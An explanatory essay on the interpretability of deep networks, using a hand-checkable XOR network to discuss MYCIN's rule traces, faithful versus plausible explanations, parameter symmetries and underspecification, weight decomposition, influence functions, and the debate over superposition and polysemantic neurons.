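# Why the decisions of deep networks are hard to explain, and what hybrid symbolic methods offer

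## What does it mean to explain a network's decision?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on examples until the function turns inputs (a photograph, a medical record, a sentence) into useful outputs (a label, a risk score, the next word). A deep network applies many layers of this arithmetic one after another. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models fitted to data to help make decisions about people. The people affected and the engineers who have to correct mistakes often want to know why a model gave a particular answer. The research field that works on this is called explainable AI or interpretability.

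Neither term has a settled meaning. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) adopts the AI researcher Tim Miller's definition of interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and concluded that it covers several different ideas.

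### Layers, weights and training

A layer takes a list of numbers x and produces another list of numbers h:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of numbers called weights, and b is a list of numbers called biases. Together they are the network's parameters, though people often call all of them "weights". Each row of W belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds its bias, and passes the total through ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without ReLU, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. The output of ReLU is the neuron's activation for that input. Activations change with every new input, but the weights stay fixed after training.

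Training starts from more or less random weights. Someone supplies examples with the right answers and chooses a measure of error, and an algorithm then repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average error on the examples. This procedure doesn't require the model to learn why an answer is right. As Lipton points out, a model can minimise its error purely by picking up correlations. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The correlation was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the care that lowered those patients' risk, since the model had recorded the correlation but not its cause.

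### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either off (0) or on (1), and let two hidden neurons feed one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

In the notation above, every entry of W is 1 and b is (0, −1). This hidden layer comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, whose page Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce for their students. Only four inputs are possible:

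| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called "exclusive or" (XOR). The activation of neuron h1 equals the number of inputs that are on. The activation of neuron h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output is h1 minus twice h2, so it is 2 − 2 = 0 when both inputs are on.

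The hidden layer is necessary because no single linear formula, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + c, can match the whole table. To match the first row, c must be 0. To match the second and third, w1 and w2 must each be 1. The formula then gives 2 on the last row, where the right answer is 0. An explanation of this network therefore cannot just report one fixed contribution for each input, because what x1 contributes depends on x2.

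### What a rule-based program could answer

Some older AI programs could answer the question "why?" directly. The best-known is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules obtained from medical experts, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) prints part of a consultation in which MYCIN has asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established (the organism is gram-negative on a standard staining test, is rod-shaped, and can grow with or without oxygen) and then displays Rule 037: given those facts, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there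 is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria common in the gut.

If the physician asks WHY again, the program moves one step up the chain to Rule 003, which uses the category to establish the organism's identity. The physician can also ask HOW the program arrived at any of the listed facts. The program cites Rule 027 for the oxygen requirement and replies that the physician supplied the staining result in answer to question 11.

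MYCIN produced these replies from a record it kept during each consultation of every goal it pursued, every rule it tried, and whether the rule succeeded or failed. To explain a step, the program looked up the entry and translated the rule into English, which was feasible because its developers had written all the rules from only 60 building blocks. The user saw a translation of the rule that had run, so the explanation could differ little from the computation.

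One could keep the same kind of record for the small network: x1 + x2 was 2, so h1 was 2 and h2 was 1, and the output was 2 − 2 = 0. This record is complete and accurate, but its entries are numbers. Physicians knew what "gram-negative" meant before MYCIN ran, whereas someone had to work through the table to find that "h2 = 1" means "both inputs are on". That takes a minute with two neurons, but deep networks can have billions of parameters.

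### Causes and reasons

Rule traces were also incomplete explanations. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, found that its explanations helped students surprisingly little. His standard example, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule contained none of this information. MYCIN could therefore show that the rule had applied but not why it was a good rule. Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical rationale. For example, it considered one kind of meningitis before another because it tried its rules in numeric order, which was the order in which they had been entered.

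So the cause of an output and the reason for it can differ, even in a program made entirely of readable rules. In the small network, the cause of the 0 on the last row is that h2 is active and the output subtracts it twice. The reason 0 is correct there is that somebody wanted a detector for "exactly one", and that fact is not in the network's eight numbers. An explanation method that examines only the network can at best recover causes. Judging whether those causes are also good reasons takes knowledge of the task, as the asthma case shows.

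### One decision, the whole model, and "rather than what?"

Someone who asks for an explanation may want to understand one decision or the model as a whole. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses the usual terms, calling an explanation of a single prediction local and an explanation of the model global. MYCIN could give both kinds. A physician could ask how it knew that a particular organism was *E. coli*, or how it decided in general that an organism might be streptococcus. For the small network, "the output is 1 because x1 is on and x2 is off" explains the second row of the table, and "the output is 1 when exactly one input is on" explains all four rows. Generalising from a local explanation is risky. Turning x1 on raises the output to 1 in the second row but lowers it to 0 in the last row, where x2 is also on.

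Many questions also contain a stated or implied contrast, such as why the system gave this answer rather than that one. For example, Scott and colleagues let users ask MYCIN why it had ruled out streptococcus for a given organism. They answered by reporting what had blocked the rules that would have led to the other conclusion. For the small network, a similar question is why the last row gives 0 rather than 1. One correct answer is that x2 is on, and another is that x1 is on, because switching off either one alone would have changed the output to 1. A method that returns only one of these answers makes a choice that the network does not determine.

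### Faithful and merely plausible

The most important distinction for judging explanation methods is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

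In the small network, h1 responds to either input and h2 only to both. A plausible but false explanation is that one neuron responds when only x1 is on, the other responds when only x2 is on, and the output adds the two. This explanation predicts all four outputs correctly and is arguably easier to follow than the true one. It describes a different network, with neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), that produces the same four outputs. The two networks can differ on inputs between 0 and 1. With both inputs at one half, the network in the table gives 1 and the other gives 0, so anyone relying on the false explanation would get that case wrong.

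Jacovi and Goldberg note that many published tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this assumption is valid. If only on/off inputs count, the two networks in the example above are a counterexample, and a test built on the assumption would penalise a method for correctly describing them differently.

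Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be worse than none in this case. They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was true would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users perform better does not help either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

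In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) therefore treats usefulness as a third quality, separate from faithfulness and plausibility, that only experiments with users can establish. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because an explanation simplifies, it must lose information and will be wrong on some inputs. They would rather have measures of how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than another proof that it is not perfectly faithful. Their argument seems right for any explanation shorter than the computation itself. The full arithmetic of the small network is perfectly faithful, but the same record for a billion weights would be no easier to read than the weights.

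### Explained afterwards or legible by construction

One response to this problem is to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin (2018) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, using the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simpler model could use race to reproduce COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS does not use race. It would then match the predictions while misdescribing how COMPAS computes them. Rudin's alternative is a model of three if-then rules that serve as their own explanation. It uses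 only age and number of past crimes, and she reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS.

Her argument is strongest when each input has a clear meaning, such as age or past crimes. Individual pixels in a photograph have no such meaning, and she concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. Rule-based models aren't always transparent either. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could work through every step of a model's calculation in reasonable time. The two-neuron network passes this test, but an unwieldy list of rules fails it. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked like any other. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the part of a language model that weighs the words of a text against one another, until later experiments cast doubt on it.

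Methods for explaining a trained network differ in how much of its internal workings they describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) contrasts attribution scores, which rate how much each input contributed to an output, with attempts to reconstruct the algorithm the network carries out internally.

### What "hybrid" covers

A hybrid method, also called neurosymbolic, combines a learned network with explicit symbols. A symbol is a discrete item with a stated meaning that rules can refer to, such as "digit is 3" or MYCIN's "gram-negative". Symbols can describe a network or take part in the decision. Suppose someone studies the finished two-neuron network and writes down "output 1 if exactly one input is on". This rule only describes the network, which would compute the same outputs even if the rule were wrong. Now suppose a network labels photographs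 of two lamps "on" or "off", and a hand-written rule uses the two labels to produce the answer. Because this rule is part of the decision, it is certain to be faithful for its own step, but it doesn't explain how the network got from pixels to "on".

*Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (July 2026), sorts 273 studies by how they use symbols. In 79 of them, researchers extracted rules or similar descriptions from a network after training. In 71, they used symbolic knowledge to shape the training, which can change what a network does without leaving anything readable inside it. In the remaining 123, they built symbols into the system, for instance as a layer of human-named concepts that the decision must pass through (a concept bottleneck) or a logical reasoner that works on the network's outputs. The review uses "hybrid" only for this last group, although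 the broader usage also includes methods whose symbols only describe a network.

A system that combines a network with symbolic logic can still make decisions that are hard to follow. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 neurosymbolic studies by whether a person could read what passes between the network and the logic, and whether a person could follow the decision. They put 74 in the lowest of five classes, where what passes between the two is typically a list of numbers with no stated meaning, and 110 in the next, where both this information and the decision are only partly readable. Seven studies reached the top three classes. The grades are Zhang and Sheng's own judgement, and the boundary between "partly" and "fully" readable is not sharp, but they had expected the logic to bring more clarity than this.

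## Why can't the reasons be read off the weights?

All eight numbers of the two-neuron network are visible, but finding out that h2 responds when both inputs are on still required a table of inputs. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: companies keep their models secret, most people have no training in reading code, and machine learning fits so many quantities at once that the result doesn't match the way people reason, whatever their training. The weights of many large models are now free to download, so an expert who studies one of them faces only the third source. That source has several causes, some much more serious than others.

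### The same function in other weights

Multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and its output weight by 0.1 changes h1's activations on the four inputs from 0, 1, 1 and 2 to 0, 10, 10 and 20. The network's output stays the same for every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). The same rescaling works for h2 if its bias is also multiplied by 10. Swapping the two neurons, together with their output weights, also leaves the output unchanged.

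Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such changes, which they call symmetries, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of n neurons can be reordered in n! ways (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the total for a network is the product of the counts for its hidden layers (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026). For a single layer of 1,000 neurons, n! has 2,568 digits. Rescaling adds infinitely many more versions.

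The size of a weight is therefore poor evidence of its importance. The largest weight in the original small network is the −2 on h2, but in the rescaled copy it is the 10 from either input into h1. Language models have a more drastic symmetry. Their attention layers compare words using two tables of weights, "query" and "key", and only a product of the two tables affects the output. One can multiply the query table by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect by adjusting the key table, so a single entry of either table means nothing by itself.

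Agreeing on a convention is a fairly good remedy for this obstacle. One can scale each ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias to a standard length, move the leftover factor into the output weight, and then match the neurons of two networks in the order that brings them closest. The original network and its rescaled copy then become identical. The remedy is complete only if a network has no other symmetries, and Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which hidden symmetries became more common in deeper ReLU networks and less common in wider ones. Still, rescaling and reordering are more like a choice of units and labels than a difference in reasoning, since any explanation of the small network also fits its rescaled copy.

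### Different networks, same answers

The alternative network from the previous section is a harder case. Its hidden neurons are k1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and k2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and its output is k1 + k2. Here are the hidden activations of both networks side by side:

| x1 | x2 | h1, h2 | k1, k2 | output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
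| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first network counts how many inputs are on. Its hidden activations are the same whichever single input is on, so nothing later in the network can depend on which one it was. The second network compares the inputs, so its hidden activations show which single input is on but are the same for "neither" and "both". Someone who had studied the first network would say the second row gives 1 "because one input is on", while someone who had studied the second would say "because the inputs differ". Rescaling or reordering the hidden units can't turn one network into the other, since they give different outputs for inputs between 0 and 1.

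Training can produce both networks. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on this task and varied only the random starting weights. In 296 runs the error fell almost to zero. After removing the effects of scale and order, they found that these 296 networks formed six clusters. They used inputs of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, and an extra output bias. Allowing for these differences, the counting network is one of the six types, with 34 runs, and the comparing network is another, with 83. The architecture, objective and data were identical in every run, so knowing them is not enough to tell which explanation is right for a given network.

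The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), he pointed out that many models can fit the same data about equally well while giving different pictures of which variables matter. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its picture is true of the world.

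With large networks, the differences show up when the inputs change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed. They tested them on fresh examples from the same source as the training data and on "stress tests" with altered or unfamiliar inputs. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast. A copy's score on ordinary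 photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones.

The copies also differed on ordinary photographs, though their overall accuracy didn't show it. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Some of that increase is unsurprising, since the copies labeled only about a quarter of the ObjectNet images correctly and an image can be mislabeled in many ways.

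These experiments mostly measure behaviour rather than reasons. D'Amour and colleagues come closest to measuring reasons in a test of BERT, a language model that they pretrained five times and then adapted 20 times each to two tasks. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models adapted to this task did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. D'Amour and colleagues then compared how similar each model rated "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with how similar it rated "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between this gap and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. So some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, which the usual accuracy test did not reveal.

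The pneumonia model failed for a different reason. The misleading link between asthma and survival was in its data, and any model that predicted the data well would have used it. In the BERT case, several solutions fit the data, and the random seed determined which one the model learned. Medical models showed some of the same variation. Ten retinal-image classifiers that differed only in their seed varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for ten skin-condition classifiers, and the extra variation could have been sampling noise for most skin types.

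### Do separately trained networks converge?

Multiplicity would matter less if large networks usually ended up with the same internal solution. Sawant and Krejčí describe this as the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal circuits. They regard it as a premise of the whole effort to understand language models, because if it is false, each network could need its own explanation, worked out from scratch.

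The evidence on whether different networks learn similar internal representations is mixed. Theiss and colleagues cite a series of studies that found similar representations in networks with different tasks, kinds of data and even architectures. One of these, by Wolfram and Schein (2025), reports that layers at similar depths in different language models generate similar activations. But Theiss and colleagues also cite work in which models with the same architecture kept idiosyncratic representations. One proposed reason to expect convergence is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that do more must become more alike.

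Theiss and colleagues show mathematically that this reasoning fails if the networks grow along with the tasks. A common way to compare two networks is to tabulate how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, and then correlate the two tables. Adding a third neuron, ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0 to the small network changes its table but not its output. Enough spare neurons can give the table an almost perfect positive or negative correlation with any other table. For 100 test inputs with more than 100 dimensions each, 4,949 extra neurons are enough. The correlation can therefore be high between networks that compute different things and low between networks that compute the same thing.

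This result shows what is possible in networks with one hidden layer, but training may well avoid such contrived cases. For example, many training recipes penalise large weights. The squares of h1's incoming and outgoing weights add up to 3 in the original network and to 200.01 after the rescaling by 10, and no rescaling brings the sum below 2.83. A strict preference for small weights would fix the scale and eliminate idle neurons. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for each of the six solutions, such a preference leaves only one possible table of similarities.

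That still only picks one version of a given function. Between the counting and the comparing network, the same preference would favour the comparing one, because its squared weights can add up to as little as 5.66, while the minimum for the counting network is 9.76. This difference has nothing to do with which account of the task is better. If large networks do converge, researchers could reuse an explanation of one network for another, which would save a lot of work, but somebody would still have to find the first explanation.

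### What a single weight does depends on the rest

The weight of −2 on h2 means "when both inputs are on, subtract 2" only because the bias of h2 is −1. If the bias were −2 and the weight stayed the same, h2 would be 0 on all four inputs, so the weight would have no effect and the output would count the inputs that are on (0, 1, 1, 2). If the bias were 0, again with the same weight, h2 would equal h1 and the outputs would be 0, −1, −1 and −2.

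An engineer also cannot tell from the weights alone which inputs occur together in the data. If the two inputs were never on together, h2 would never be active, and the network would behave as a detector for "at least one".

A late neuron in a deep network takes the activations of earlier neurons as its inputs, so its output depends on every layer before it. Grouping the weights by neuron doesn't solve this problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks don't divide naturally into their architectural parts, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

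### An account of a billion weights

Suppose a description of a network with a billion weights gives each weight one printed line, stating which units it connects and how strongly. At 50 lines a page and 500 pages a volume, the description would fill 40,000 volumes. Someone who read a line every two seconds without sleeping would finish in about 63 years. An ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights again for each word or word fragment it produces, so a full record of how it wrote a hundred-word answer would be at least a hundred times as long as this list of weights.

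Something very long can still be easy to understand if it has a short description, as a multiplication table with a billion entries does. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the weights of a trained network generally have no such description. Their easy case is noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but an unbeatable strategy of three rules. For the board game Go, people have long tried to distil good play into instruction books, largely without success. An image classifier has to contain many particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no general principle generates these. According to Lillicrap and Kording, attempts to shrink networks for the ImageNet photograph collection had mostly stalled at around 100,000 free parameters. That is still four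 volumes on the scale above, and they add that a person can't make sense of the compressed networks anyway.

Unlike a trained network's weights, its architecture, objective and learning rule can be described briefly, in fewer than 100 lines of code plus a pointer to the data. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people currently understand a network best through the process that produced it.

This account of what engineers know seems right, but it doesn't tell a loan applicant why a network rejected them. Theiss and colleagues' XOR runs all used the same training recipe but ended in six different solutions. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models also shared a recipe but differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. The recipe explains why a network is accurate, but not how that particular network reached a particular answer.

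The argument against short descriptions also has two gaps. First, it is strongest for tasks that depend on many unrelated facts. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Researchers later worked out that it used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. This method has a compact description, even though a person wouldn't do the sum that way. Second, Lillicrap and Kording are concerned with a description complete enough to do the network's job. An explanation of one decision can be much shorter if most of the network played no part in it. An explanation of why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" can presumably leave out what the network has stored about balloons.

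### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to exploit that second gap by writing the network's weights as a sum of many simple components, of which only a few matter for any one input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises earlier versions, including one that kept a fixed number of the most influential components for each batch of examples and a successor that instead learned to estimate which components an input needs.

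The most developed version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They break each table of weights into pieces that read one pattern from the layer's input and write one pattern to its output. They then adjust the pieces until they have four properties:

- the pieces add up to the original weights;
- as few pieces as possible matter for any given input;
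- removing the pieces that don't matter, in any combination, leaves the output intact;
- each piece is as simple as possible.

The small network shows why the first property isn't enough. All four weights from the inputs to the hidden neurons are 1. One can treat this table of weights as a single piece that adds the inputs and sends the total to both neurons, or split it into one piece per neuron or one piece per input. All three versions add up to the original table, and all their pieces are of the simple read-one, write-one kind. But when both inputs are on, the single-piece version needs only one piece, while each of the others needs two. The second property therefore favours the single piece, which matches the description of this network as one that counts.

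The third property guards against pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although each has an effect. Earlier methods removed random combinations of pieces and could miss such cases. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination that does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They report that most of the resulting pieces had a role a person could recognise, and that the pieces were about as interpretable as the units of transcoders, a rival technique that imitates a layer's behaviour instead of dividing its weights. Some pieces described operations spread across several attention heads, which earlier techniques had struggled to separate. They also traced how the model chooses a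 possessive pronoun such as "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets, and they rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. The last experiment is the most persuasive, because a mistaken account of the weights would probably not have led to a predictable change.

The model is tiny by current standards, though. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) reports a decomposition of Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. They think the weights alone can be decomposed in more than one way, and they narrow the choice by tying each piece to patterns in the model's activations.

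If these methods hold up on larger models, they would do much to solve the problems of size and interdependent weights. But they assume that a network consists of separable parts and uses only some of them at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, and say that whether "true" mechanisms exist outside toy networks is partly a philosophical question. The methods also don't remove the Rashomon effect, because even a perfect decomposition of the counting network describes only that network, and the next training run may produce the comparing one.

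### Tracing a decision to the training examples

Since the weights come from the data, one might skip them and ask which training examples were responsible for a decision. The standard tool is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced into statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang adapted to modern machine learning in 2017. It estimates what would have happened if training had left out one example, without repeating the training. The estimated change in the error on a test case t after removing a training example z is

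change ≈ (1/n) · g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The list g(z) contains the slope of the error on z with respect to each weight, and g(t) is the same for the test case. H is a table of curvatures describing how steeply the average training error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A large positive result means z helped the network with t.

A model with a single parameter shows how this works. It predicts the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which is 4, and its error on each value is half the squared distance between the prediction and that value. The curvature is then 1, and the slope for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula estimates that removing the 10 would shift the prediction by −6/5, to 2.8. The true average of the other four numbers is 2.5. The estimated shift is in the right direction but too small, because the formula treats removing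 a value as a small change.

In a deep network the approximations are much rougher. For a billion weights, H has a billion times a billion entries, too many to store or invert exactly. In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless applied an approximate version to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023. They found that a training text lost nearly all its influence when they reversed the order of its key phrases, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than the fact the text expressed.

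Multiplicity is also a problem for the formula, which describes a small shift from the solution that training reached. In the XOR experiment, retraining could lead to a different type of solution even with no example removed, so there may be no single answer to what would have happened without a given example.

Influential examples have one advantage over weights: they consist of things people already understand. For the pneumonia model, a correct list would probably include records of asthma patients who survived. The list would not include the rule the model had learned from them, but a physician reading the records might remember how intensively the hospital had treated these patients.

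## Do single neurons stand for anything a person can name?

Single neurons would be as easy to understand as training examples if each responded to one thing that people have a word for. An explanation of a decision could then list the active neurons, much as MYCIN listed the facts it had established. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought this wouldn't work for large networks. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped persuade them said that they had misread the evidence, and researchers have since argued about how much of the older view is still right.

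### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous hard case, popularized by *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can generate images that activate it as strongly as possible. For this neuron, AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* shows that the images contain cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to inputs that seem unrelated. A monosemantic neuron responds strongly to only one feature.

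Polysemanticity depends partly on how an observer describes the inputs. Neuron h1 in the small XOR network is active when only x1 is on and also when only x2 is on. Someone who thinks of x1 and x2 as unrelated would report two meanings, while someone who had worked through the table would report one, the number of inputs that are on.

*Zoom In* also proposed a possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. In one circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" in neurons also used for other features, so that later layers could recover it, and they called this superposition. A neuron could also look polysemantic because the tool used to study it was poor or because the observer missed what its inputs had in common.

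### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues worked out when superposition would benefit a network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their simplest network takes a list x of feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Wᵀ is the table W with its rows and columns exchanged. Each column of W is an arrow that shows the direction in which the network stores one feature. If there are five features and h has two numbers, the five arrows lie in a plane, where at most two can be at right angles to each other. The network can store two features without interference and ignore the other three, or it can store more than two and let them interfere.

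Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

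A simplified version, in which all features are equally important and either on (1) or off (0), shows why. Neighbouring arrows of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, each arrow has a length of 1.203, and every bias is −0.447. If only one feature is on, its own output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get negative totals, which ReLU turns into zero. The network has therefore rebuilt all five values correctly from two numbers.

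The network makes errors when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, it outputs 1.447 for each instead of 1. If they aren't, it outputs 0 for both and 0.447 for the feature between them, which is off. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once and decodes the combination as "apple".

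Whether these errors are worth accepting depends on how often they happen. The table compares the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average for the other three. The comparison assumes that features switch on independently, and adds up the squared errors over all five features.

| How often each feature is on | Two or more on together | Average error, pentagon | Average error, two features stored |
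|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 8% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 50% of the time | 81% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

Overlapping is the better choice only when features are rare. Most features of real data are plausibly rare, since most photographs contain no cat and most sentences don't mention Colorado.

The pentagon also produces units that look polysemantic. If one arrow points along the axis of the first number in h, that number is nonzero for all five features and the second number is nonzero for four. When the features are equally important, any of them could have ended up next to any other, so sharing a unit doesn't show that two features are related. If superposition was the right explanation, researchers couldn't learn much by looking at neurons directly, so they turned to second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, that try to separate the overlapping features.

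But the toy model shows only that superposition can arise and when it pays. It can't establish that superposition produced the cat-and-car neuron.

### Cammarata's reversal

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay that rejects the superposition account of InceptionV1. He writes that he and Chris Olah found the circuit with the car and dog neurons in 2019, and that he never saw another of its kind. If the superposition account were right, later neurons would have to read "car" back out of the dog neurons, but he now says that none do.

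He now describes the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. This is better than a relabelling after the fact because it makes different predictions about other images. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, which the description "cats and cars" would not predict, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

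The label "V shape" explains less about any particular decision than "cat" would have. If the neuron is active for both a cat and a car, the network must use other neurons to tell them apart, and an explanation of why it answered "cat" has to include those neurons too.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing early in training and then adds others, each related to the one before. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case from the essay, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and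 translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words.

Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron are an almost arbitrary mix, whereas under recursive generalisation a history connects them, and a patient observer can hope to find it. But a patient observer can find a connection between almost any two things, so a proposed connection should be tested on new inputs, as with the pool table, and the test should be repeated for many neurons chosen at random.

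The essay's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer. He blames architectural problems in the later layers, made worse by weak tools. After he made standard architectural improvements, keeping the model size and training data the same, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated things in single neurons, these changes shouldn't have helped so much.

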